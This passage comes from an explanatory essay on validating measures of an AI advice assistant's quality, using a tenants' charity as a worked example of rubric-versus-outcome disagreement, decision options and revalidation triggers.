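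For the charity, the dispute is mostly about what to call the results, since it needs to examine consequences on either view. Recording consequences separately from accuracy helps it choose the right remedy, which is new data or retraining if the measure is faulty, and a change of policy if an accurate measure is being used harmfully. But the charity shouldn't treat consequences and accuracy as unrelated, because an unexpected harm is often the first sign of a fault nobody thought to test for.

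*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, including whose values the criteria reflect and whether anyone should evaluate the quality at all. Because side effects are hard to predict, the paper follows Messick's advice to compare a measure's effects with those of realistic alternatives. The charity's alternatives include the old assistant, a human adviser with a three-week waiting list, and a leaflet about the notice rule. A reward model with obvious faults might still do more good than a three-week wait for an adviser.

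### When several measures survive

If the charity has done all this and the rubric and the task outcome still disagree about the new assistant, it has three main options.

The charity can require that neither measure shows a loss before it releases the assistant. This protects tenants from a change that is harmful by one credible measure. But each extra measure makes the charity more likely to block a real improvement, especially when the measures are noisy. To allow for this, the charity can decide before it sees the results to accept a small loss on either measure, such as 0.02.

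One option is to restrict the definition to cases where the measures agree. Suppose half the messages are about repairs and deposits, and half are about rent increases and evictions. The invented gains for the two halves average to the overall figures.

| Messages | Gain by expert rubric | Gain by task outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs and deposits | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Rent increases and evictions | +0.08 | −0.16 |
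| All messages | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The charity could let the new assistant handle repairs and deposits and keep the old one for the rest. It should confirm the pattern on new messages first, because anyone who divides results in enough ways will eventually find a group in which the measures agree. The charity could also use the scores only to choose which replies an adviser should check. A wrong score would then waste a few minutes of the adviser's time, and the argument from score to decision would need fewer assumptions.

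Finally, the charity can defer the decision and collect more evidence. This makes most sense when a particular study could settle the matter, such as asking tenants whether they wanted a delay. But in the meantime, tenants keep using an assistant that may be worse. If the true gain is somewhere between −0.05 and +0.10, releasing the new assistant could leave tenants worse off by at most 0.05, while keeping the old one could deny them a gain of up to 0.10. A charity that wanted to keep its largest possible mistake small would therefore release the new assistant, while one that wanted to rule out making advice worse on average would wait. Waiting is easier to defend for advice about evictions, where a mistake can lead to a tenant losing their home, than for advice about a leaking tap.

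### When to validate again

Messick calls validity "an evolving property" and validation a continuing process, because what a score means can change with the people and the setting. But Chehbouni and colleagues find that users of LLM judges often apply a judge to a new task because earlier studies seemed to have validated it. Suppliers may also update a model without telling anyone, so the charity could be using a different judge from the one it tested.

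The written argument helps here, because the charity can work out which inference a change affects and repeat only the tests behind it.

| What changes | What becomes doubtful | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The city changes its notice period | Whether old staff choices still reflect informed wishes | Edited replies with the new period, and new staff comparisons |
| A supplier updates the model behind the LLM judge | Every result that used the judge | The judge's scores on a stored set of replies |
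| The charity starts work in another city | Whether staff and tenants there mean the same thing by "helpful" | Comparisons between groups, and local informed verdicts |
| The developer trains the assistant further | Whether the score still tracks help | Advisers' marks at each new step |
| The trustees revise the definition | Which results to expect | The revised predictions, on new data |
| A manager wants to rank advisers by the scores | Everything after the score itself | A new argument for the new use |
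| Complaints rise in one group of tenants | Whether the measure is fair to that group | Informed verdicts from that group |

Some changes will go unnoticed, so the charity also needs a regular check. If it collects 50 informed verdicts a year and finds a correlation of 0.50 with the rubric, the true correlation could be from about 0.26 to 0.68. That sample would reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline. To detect a gradual decline, the charity would have to pool several years of verdicts or pay for more calls. Before the first check, it should decide what result would make it stop using the scores and who has the authority to make that decision.
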